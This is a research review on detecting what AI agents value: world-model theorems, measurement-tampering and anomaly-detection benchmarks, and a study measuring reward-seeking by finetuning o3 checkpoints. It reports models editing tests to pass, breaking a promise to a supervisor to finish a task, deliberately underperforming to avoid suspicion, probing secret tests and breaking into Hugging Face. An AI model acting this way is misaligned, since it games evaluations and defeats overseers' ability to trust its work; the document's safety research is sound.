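*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions when something in that environment changes. The changes act on one variable at a time, such as soaking the soil or reversing the camera's colours, and can occur with any probability. If an agent chooses optimally under all of them, its choices determine a causal model of every variable that influences its reward, except in finely tuned cases. If it is only nearly optimal, its choices determine an approximate model, with errors that shrink as the agent improves.

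The proof uses the point at which the best decision changes to recover the agent's belief. Suppose the plant robot has seen a brown image, believes the soil is wet with probability 0.1, and has to report whether it is wet. The experimenter tells it that someone will soak the soil with probability x before checking the report. The chance of wet soil is then 0.1 + 0.9x, so to maximize its chance of being right, the robot should switch from "dry" to "wet" when x passes 4/9, or about 0.44. An observer who sees it switch there can calculate its original belief of 0.1.

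This theorem allows for partial observability, since the agent may see only some of the variables. But it requires that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it covers a robot that reports on the soil rather than one that waters it. The model it implies also includes everything that influences the reward, even indirectly. If the robot's job were to predict the colour of the next image, its reward would depend on the soil through the image, so the theorem would still imply a model of the soil.

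Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow actions to change the environment, but they assume that the agent sees the whole state. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change. The agent can pursue many different goals on request, including sequences of up to n steps such as "reach this state, then that one". Let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

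√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the plant robot could see the soil, and wet soil dried overnight with probability 0.3. The observer offers the robot a choice between two goals: that the soil dries on at most k of the next N nights that start wet, or that it dries on more than k. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. As the observer raises k, the robot's choice switches when k is near 0.3N, which lets the observer estimate the probability. With goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate's error is at most 0.065 for an optimal robot and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often.

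Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals about the next state. The plant robot in the main example is such an agent because it takes one action and stops.

Cifuentes (2026) states in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the result extends to partially observable environments and to agents that choose at random. An agent cannot avoid learning the model by choosing at random, because a competent agent still has to favour a goal that is much likelier than the alternative. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has to choose the likelier of two such goals more than half the time if its best chance of success is above 0.625. The method for random agents requires a failure rate below one half.

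These theorems do not settle what the plant robot values, for two reasons. First, "contains" means that an observer could reconstruct the model by asking the agent to make enough choices. It does not mean that the network has a separate variable for wet soil, or that a decoder could find one. Second, the observer must already know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour and a model of the world to find its goal, whereas their method uses the behaviour and the goal to find the model. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the model still faces the problem of mistaken beliefs. Bellot and colleagues found a similar limit in their work on predicting behaviour in new settings.

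### Separating "looks right" from "is right"

If a network tracks both the soil and the image, an observer might be able to tell from its activations when the two disagree. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* tests this with networks that predict measurements. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that initially holds a diamond. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In some programs the diamond is gone, but a hard rock and some altered code make all three measurements come out as if it were still there.

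The researchers first train a network to predict the measurements. They then try to turn it into a detector of real diamonds without using labels for the difficult cases. They have a trusted set of simple programs, in which the measurements are always correct. They score each method by its AUROC, which is how often it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The methods exploit different clues:

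- One trains a decoder to recognise cases where the measurements disagree with each other, as they might after a failed attempt at tampering. It then looks for the same signs where all the measurements are positive.
- Another removes from the activations the direction that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive. It then trains a decoder on the trusted set, in the hope that what remains is the truth.
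- A third trains a decoder to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones. This works if fakes look stranger to the network than real successes do.

On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a decoder trained on the true answers. A second dataset contained stories about an AI that must earn a profit and sometimes fools the auditors instead. The decoder trained on the true answers was almost perfect on these stories, but no method trained without them came close, and some scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the fakes higher. On a dataset of computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method beat the simplest baselines.

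The stories are the most instructive case for the plant robot. The network's activations can be used to tell real success from apparent success almost perfectly, but an observer without labels may not find out how. Real tampering could also be harder to detect than the tampering in the stories, because the researchers wrote that tampering into the data and no agent was trying to evade the detector.

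Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a broader approach that flags any unusual internal activity. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors' trusted examples were easy, correctly answered questions. When the detectors also had access to unlabelled test questions, the best one averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked on every task.

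In an earlier version of the test, all the normal prompts used the same name, so a detector could succeed by checking for that name. When Johnston and colleagues used many names, with different ones for training and testing, detection became harder on most tasks. Similarly, if every trusted example for the plant robot came from the same room, a detector could succeed by checking for that room.

Both papers test whether activations reveal a difference that an observer would care about, but not which side of that difference the agent pursues. For example, a robot that values green images could clearly represent that the soil is dry and the image is green, yet have no reason to change this.

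### Editing the soil and the image separately

A more direct experiment would put the image and the soil in conflict, edit the network's representation of each, and see which edit changes the robot's choice. Suppose the robot knows the filter is already on the lens and believes from an earlier brown image that the soil is wet with probability 0.1. The robot can water the soil or do nothing. The experimenter can raise the robot's belief that the soil is wet to 0.9 or change its representation of the filter from on to off.

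| What the network represents | Wet-soil reward: do nothing | Wet-soil reward: water | Green-image reward: do nothing | Green-image reward: water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil probably dry, filter on (no edit) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Soil edited to probably wet, filter on | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Soil probably dry, filter edited to off | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.7 |

If the robot values wet soil, editing the soil makes it stop watering, and editing the filter has no effect. If it values green images, editing the filter makes it start watering, and editing the soil has no effect. When the network also estimates each action's value, the experimenter can check whether those estimates change as shown in the table.

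The soil edit is informative only if the filter is on. Without the filter, a robot that believed the soil was wet would also expect a green image, so it would stop watering after the edit whichever goal it had.

None of the studies described above ran this experiment. Lambrechts and colleagues measured information but did not edit it. Arghal and colleagues edited activations, but in grids where the model's observations were accurate. The work on measurement tampering used cases where appearance and truth conflicted, but its networks classified examples and did not choose actions.

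The experimenter would first have to show that the edits work. After the soil edit, the network should predict that the soil probe will read "wet" and that the filtered image will still be green. A random change of the same size should produce neither prediction. If the edits fail these checks, as they might when the information is spread over many layers, the experimenter can't infer anything about the goal from an unchanged choice.

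A successful soil edit could also have more than one explanation. Wet soil is usually dark, so the experimenter may have edited the network's representation of dark soil instead of wet soil. The test should therefore include soil darkened with ink. The robot may also have learned a fixed rule to water whenever its memory indicates dry soil. The edit would change the robot's behavior in the same way whether it followed this rule or pursued a goal. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could convince the robot that the can holds ink instead of water and see whether it still pours.

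## Language models: doing the task or satisfying the grader

Experimenters can often change what a language model believes by training it on new text, without locating the belief in its activations. They can therefore run something like the reversed-camera experiment on a language model. The model may have learned to value an appearance, usually the score from its grader (the person, model or program that evaluates its output), or it may have learned to value doing what the user or developer wants.

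As with the plant robot, a model that aims to do the task and one that aims to satisfy the grader give the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. But the robot's camera is its own sensor, whereas the grader belongs to someone else, and the model often never sees the verdict. A goal about the verdict is therefore a world-state reward as defined here, like a goal about the photographs on the owner's phone. The model's beliefs about its grader also come largely from text. The robot can compare a filtered image with the soil probe, but a model that has read that graders like short answers usually has no way to test that claim.

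### What counts as reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will reward. The paper counts reward models in training, scoring programs in evaluations and monitors in deployment as graders. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

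A model can score highly without being reward-seeking. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a grader, so it doesn't meet the definition. A model can also meet the definition on some inputs but not others. It may reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

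In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 4.

### Why prompts are a poor way to change the belief

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt, as in the odd-number test, is easy, but the experimenter usually has to say something false, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular style of code, and the model may not believe it. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the evaluator wants. In one run, GPT-5.5 reasoned, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

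Højmark and colleagues tested models with prompts anyway. When they instructed a model to please one party above all others, the test correctly identified that party. It also showed that an early and a late o3 checkpoint both leaned towards the grader, but not which leaned more. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader's lead over the user rose from 56 percentage points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while its lead over OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences were elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

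The researchers distrust these results partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase during training. That is a weak reason, since the study was meant to test this expectation. A better reason is that GPT-5.5's results reversed when a one-line tag was added to the user's message, which should not change what a model values. The tag mentioned a "subtle bug", and adding it turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it.

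### Contrastive belief updates

The alternative is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated articles, memos and papers written as if some claim were true. Højmark and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Choose a harmless coding decision, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a one-line Python expression) or a for-loop.
2. Finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another party prefers loops.
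3. Finetune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, with no mention of these preferences, and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The other party is the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law, which serves as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Each copy of the model reads roughly 9,200 documents, half about each party. The documents describe what the parties want but never how AI models respond, because the model might just imitate the behaviour described.

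The researchers include an opposing party to prevent what they call belief transfer. If the plant robot learned only that its owner's scoring app rewards dry soil, it might water less even if it cared about the owner's wishes, because it would infer that the owner wants dry soil. This happened in early experiments with a single party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional EU rule requiring comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. If the documents instead state that the app rewards dry soil and the owner wants wet soil, the robot cannot both score well on the app and do what the owner wants.

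Let R be the rate at which a copy uses feature f. G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the other party prefers the opposite. The measure is

gap = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit, or log-odds, prevents the measure from shrinking just because a rate is already near 0 or 100 per cent.

Suppose a language model is Boltzmann-rational with a constant β, which measures how consistently it acts on its values. It gains g from pleasing the grader, d from pleasing the other party, and u from using f for reasons of its own. The log-odds of f are β(u + g − d) in the first copy and β(u + d − g) in the second, so the gap is 2β(g − d). Although u cancels out, the gap still depends on β, so a model that acted more consistently on the same values would have a larger gap.

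### Models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users did not than when those preferences were swapped.

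The results were less clear for the version trained to please users, whose average gap slightly favoured the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the version's training, since the finetuning had to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. The finetuning did move the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change between two versions of a model than at determining which party a single version favours. Differences between the two sets of documents, such as how believable they are, could also bias a single gap, but they would affect both versions alike.

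The researchers then tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. These models had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The table gives the percentage-point gap in favour of the grader for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Original, average over three parties | Reward hacker, average over three parties | Original, grader against users | Reward hacker, grader against users |
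|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 7 |

The documents did not mention test editing, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not obviously make a model switch to comprehensions. Redwood had also judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference in the table. But nobody knew, independently of this method, how much either model valued its grader's approval. Using the larger gaps as evidence that the method works therefore requires assuming that reward-hacking training makes models more reward-seeking, and vice versa.

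### What changed during the o3 run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers finetuned 36 copies, covering every pair of parties, three style choices and both directions. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against users, leadership and EU law, with an estimated probability that rounds to 1. Pairs without the grader served as controls, because a general increase in obedience to whoever the documents described should have affected them too. The gaps in these pairs stayed small. The probability of any growth was 0.62 for users against leadership, 0.84 for leadership against EU law and 0.98 for users against EU law. The gap between users and EU law therefore probably did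 grow, though much less than the gaps involving the grader.

The growth also varied by task. It was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader gained on users was only 0.17.

The controls cannot rule out that the late checkpoint valued the same things as before but acted on them more reliably. In that case, every gap would grow in proportion, and a gap near zero would stay near zero. Style choices are also a weak test of how much a model values approval. A model with only a weak preference about quotation marks might follow the grader's preference there but not on anything important.

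### Breaking a promise

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with honesty in place of style. In one task, an agent needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, but to get them it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

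| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second task, where the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

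Greater consistency alone cannot explain this result. It would push each rate further from 50 per cent, so the rate should have fallen from the early checkpoint's 40 per cent, but it rose to 87 per cent in the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint must also weigh either the grader's approval or finishing the task differently than the early one did.

The documents left the late checkpoint's rate of breaking promises near its original level when the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, and lowered the rate when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below the original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty and promises more prominent in the model's reasoning. This would affect both copies, so the gap between their rates is more informative than either rate alone.

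### Whether the model chose between the two parties

The late checkpoint may have sided with the grader because it valued the grader's approval more, or because it remembered only what the grader wanted. The o3 checkpoints' written reasoning almost never mentioned the other parties' preferences. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader rewarded single quotes but not that the leadership wanted double quotes, and it used single quotes. A model that cared equally about both parties could have made the same choice if it recalled only the grader's preference.

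All four checkpoints recalled both parties' preferences well when asked directly, so they had beliefs about what each party wanted. Højmark and colleagues also found that each model trained to please one party remembered that party's preferences best, which suggests that poor recall of a party's preferences can result from not valuing that party. But a model pretrained on years of stories about unit tests, then trained on coding tasks, might think of graders without having their approval as a goal.

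When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, the gap still grew against all three parties, with a probability of at least 0.997. This check relied on few answers, because at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers qualified on each of ten sets of tasks.

The promise task gives a clearer example of a choice. The late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the agent completes the task. It then wrote that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, and chose to make the promise and break it. The researchers say they cherry-picked this transcript, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

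The method also depends on the model accepting the documents as true. A search of about 80,000 answers across all the model families found one in which a model wondered whether the information was a red herring, but the search could find only written doubts. The researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models that notice implanted beliefs.

### Approval as an end or a means

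A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or want it to protect something else (instrumental reward-seeking). For example, it might seek approval to avoid further training that would change its goals. The definition covers both, and the gap does not distinguish them.

The plant robot example shows why. Suppose the soil dries out every night, so the robot can earn 0.8 each day by watering. On the first day only, an app scores the robot, giving a high score for dry soil and a low score for wet soil. If the robot gets a low score, the owner replaces it with probability 0.5. Otherwise it works for nine more days. A robot that values only wet soil expects to earn 0.8 + 0.5 × 7.2 = 4.4 if it waters on the first day, and 7.2 if it leaves the soil dry. It therefore does what the app rewards, even though it doesn't value the score itself.

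If the robot learns that the score will not affect its future, watering is worth 0.8 + 7.2 = 8, so it waters. A robot that values a good score more than a day of watering leaves the soil dry whether or not the score affects its future. Both robots follow the app while its score has consequences, so changing only what the app rewards would not tell them apart. The experimenter would also have to change what the robots believe happens after a low score.

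The same approach could work for language models. One set of documents could say that low scores lead to further training, and another that nobody acts on them. A model that sought approval only to avoid retraining should follow the grader less after reading the second set. A model that followed the grader just as closely might value approval for its own sake, have another use for it, or be following a habit from training.

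The results also apply only to the inputs tested, mostly short programming tasks. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run. Since those checkpoints had no safety training, the figures do not show how the released o3 would behave.

### Other signs of attention to graders

Developers' own reports from 2026 describe similar behaviour in other models. Højmark and colleagues summarise several of Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on how a model behaved in testing:

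- Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. A monitor that reads the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
- Claude Mythos Preview gained access to answers it was not authorised to see. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
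- Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward, and this distinction grew during training. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

The last result is the most informative because it came from an intervention, like the editing experiments proposed for the plant robot. But the system card describes most of the changes as superficial, mainly fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarize their study in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They classify the Opus and Fable findings as evidence of grader awareness, which a model can have without trying to please its grader, and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

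Some models go further and investigate the grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. Such behaviour shows that an agent is directing effort at the grader, but the agent could be doing this because it values a high score or because it takes passing the tests to be its task.

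*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies the effects of rewarding misbehaviour during training, separates some of these possibilities by examining a model's reasoning. A user claims to be one of the model's graders and makes a request. A second model reads the reasoning and records whether it mentions the grader, gives the grader's wishes as a reason to answer, or suspects a test. Only giving the grader's wishes as a reason would point to reward-seeking. The second model does not see the final answer, so it could miss cases where the first model followed the grader without saying so, or considered the grader's wishes and then refused.
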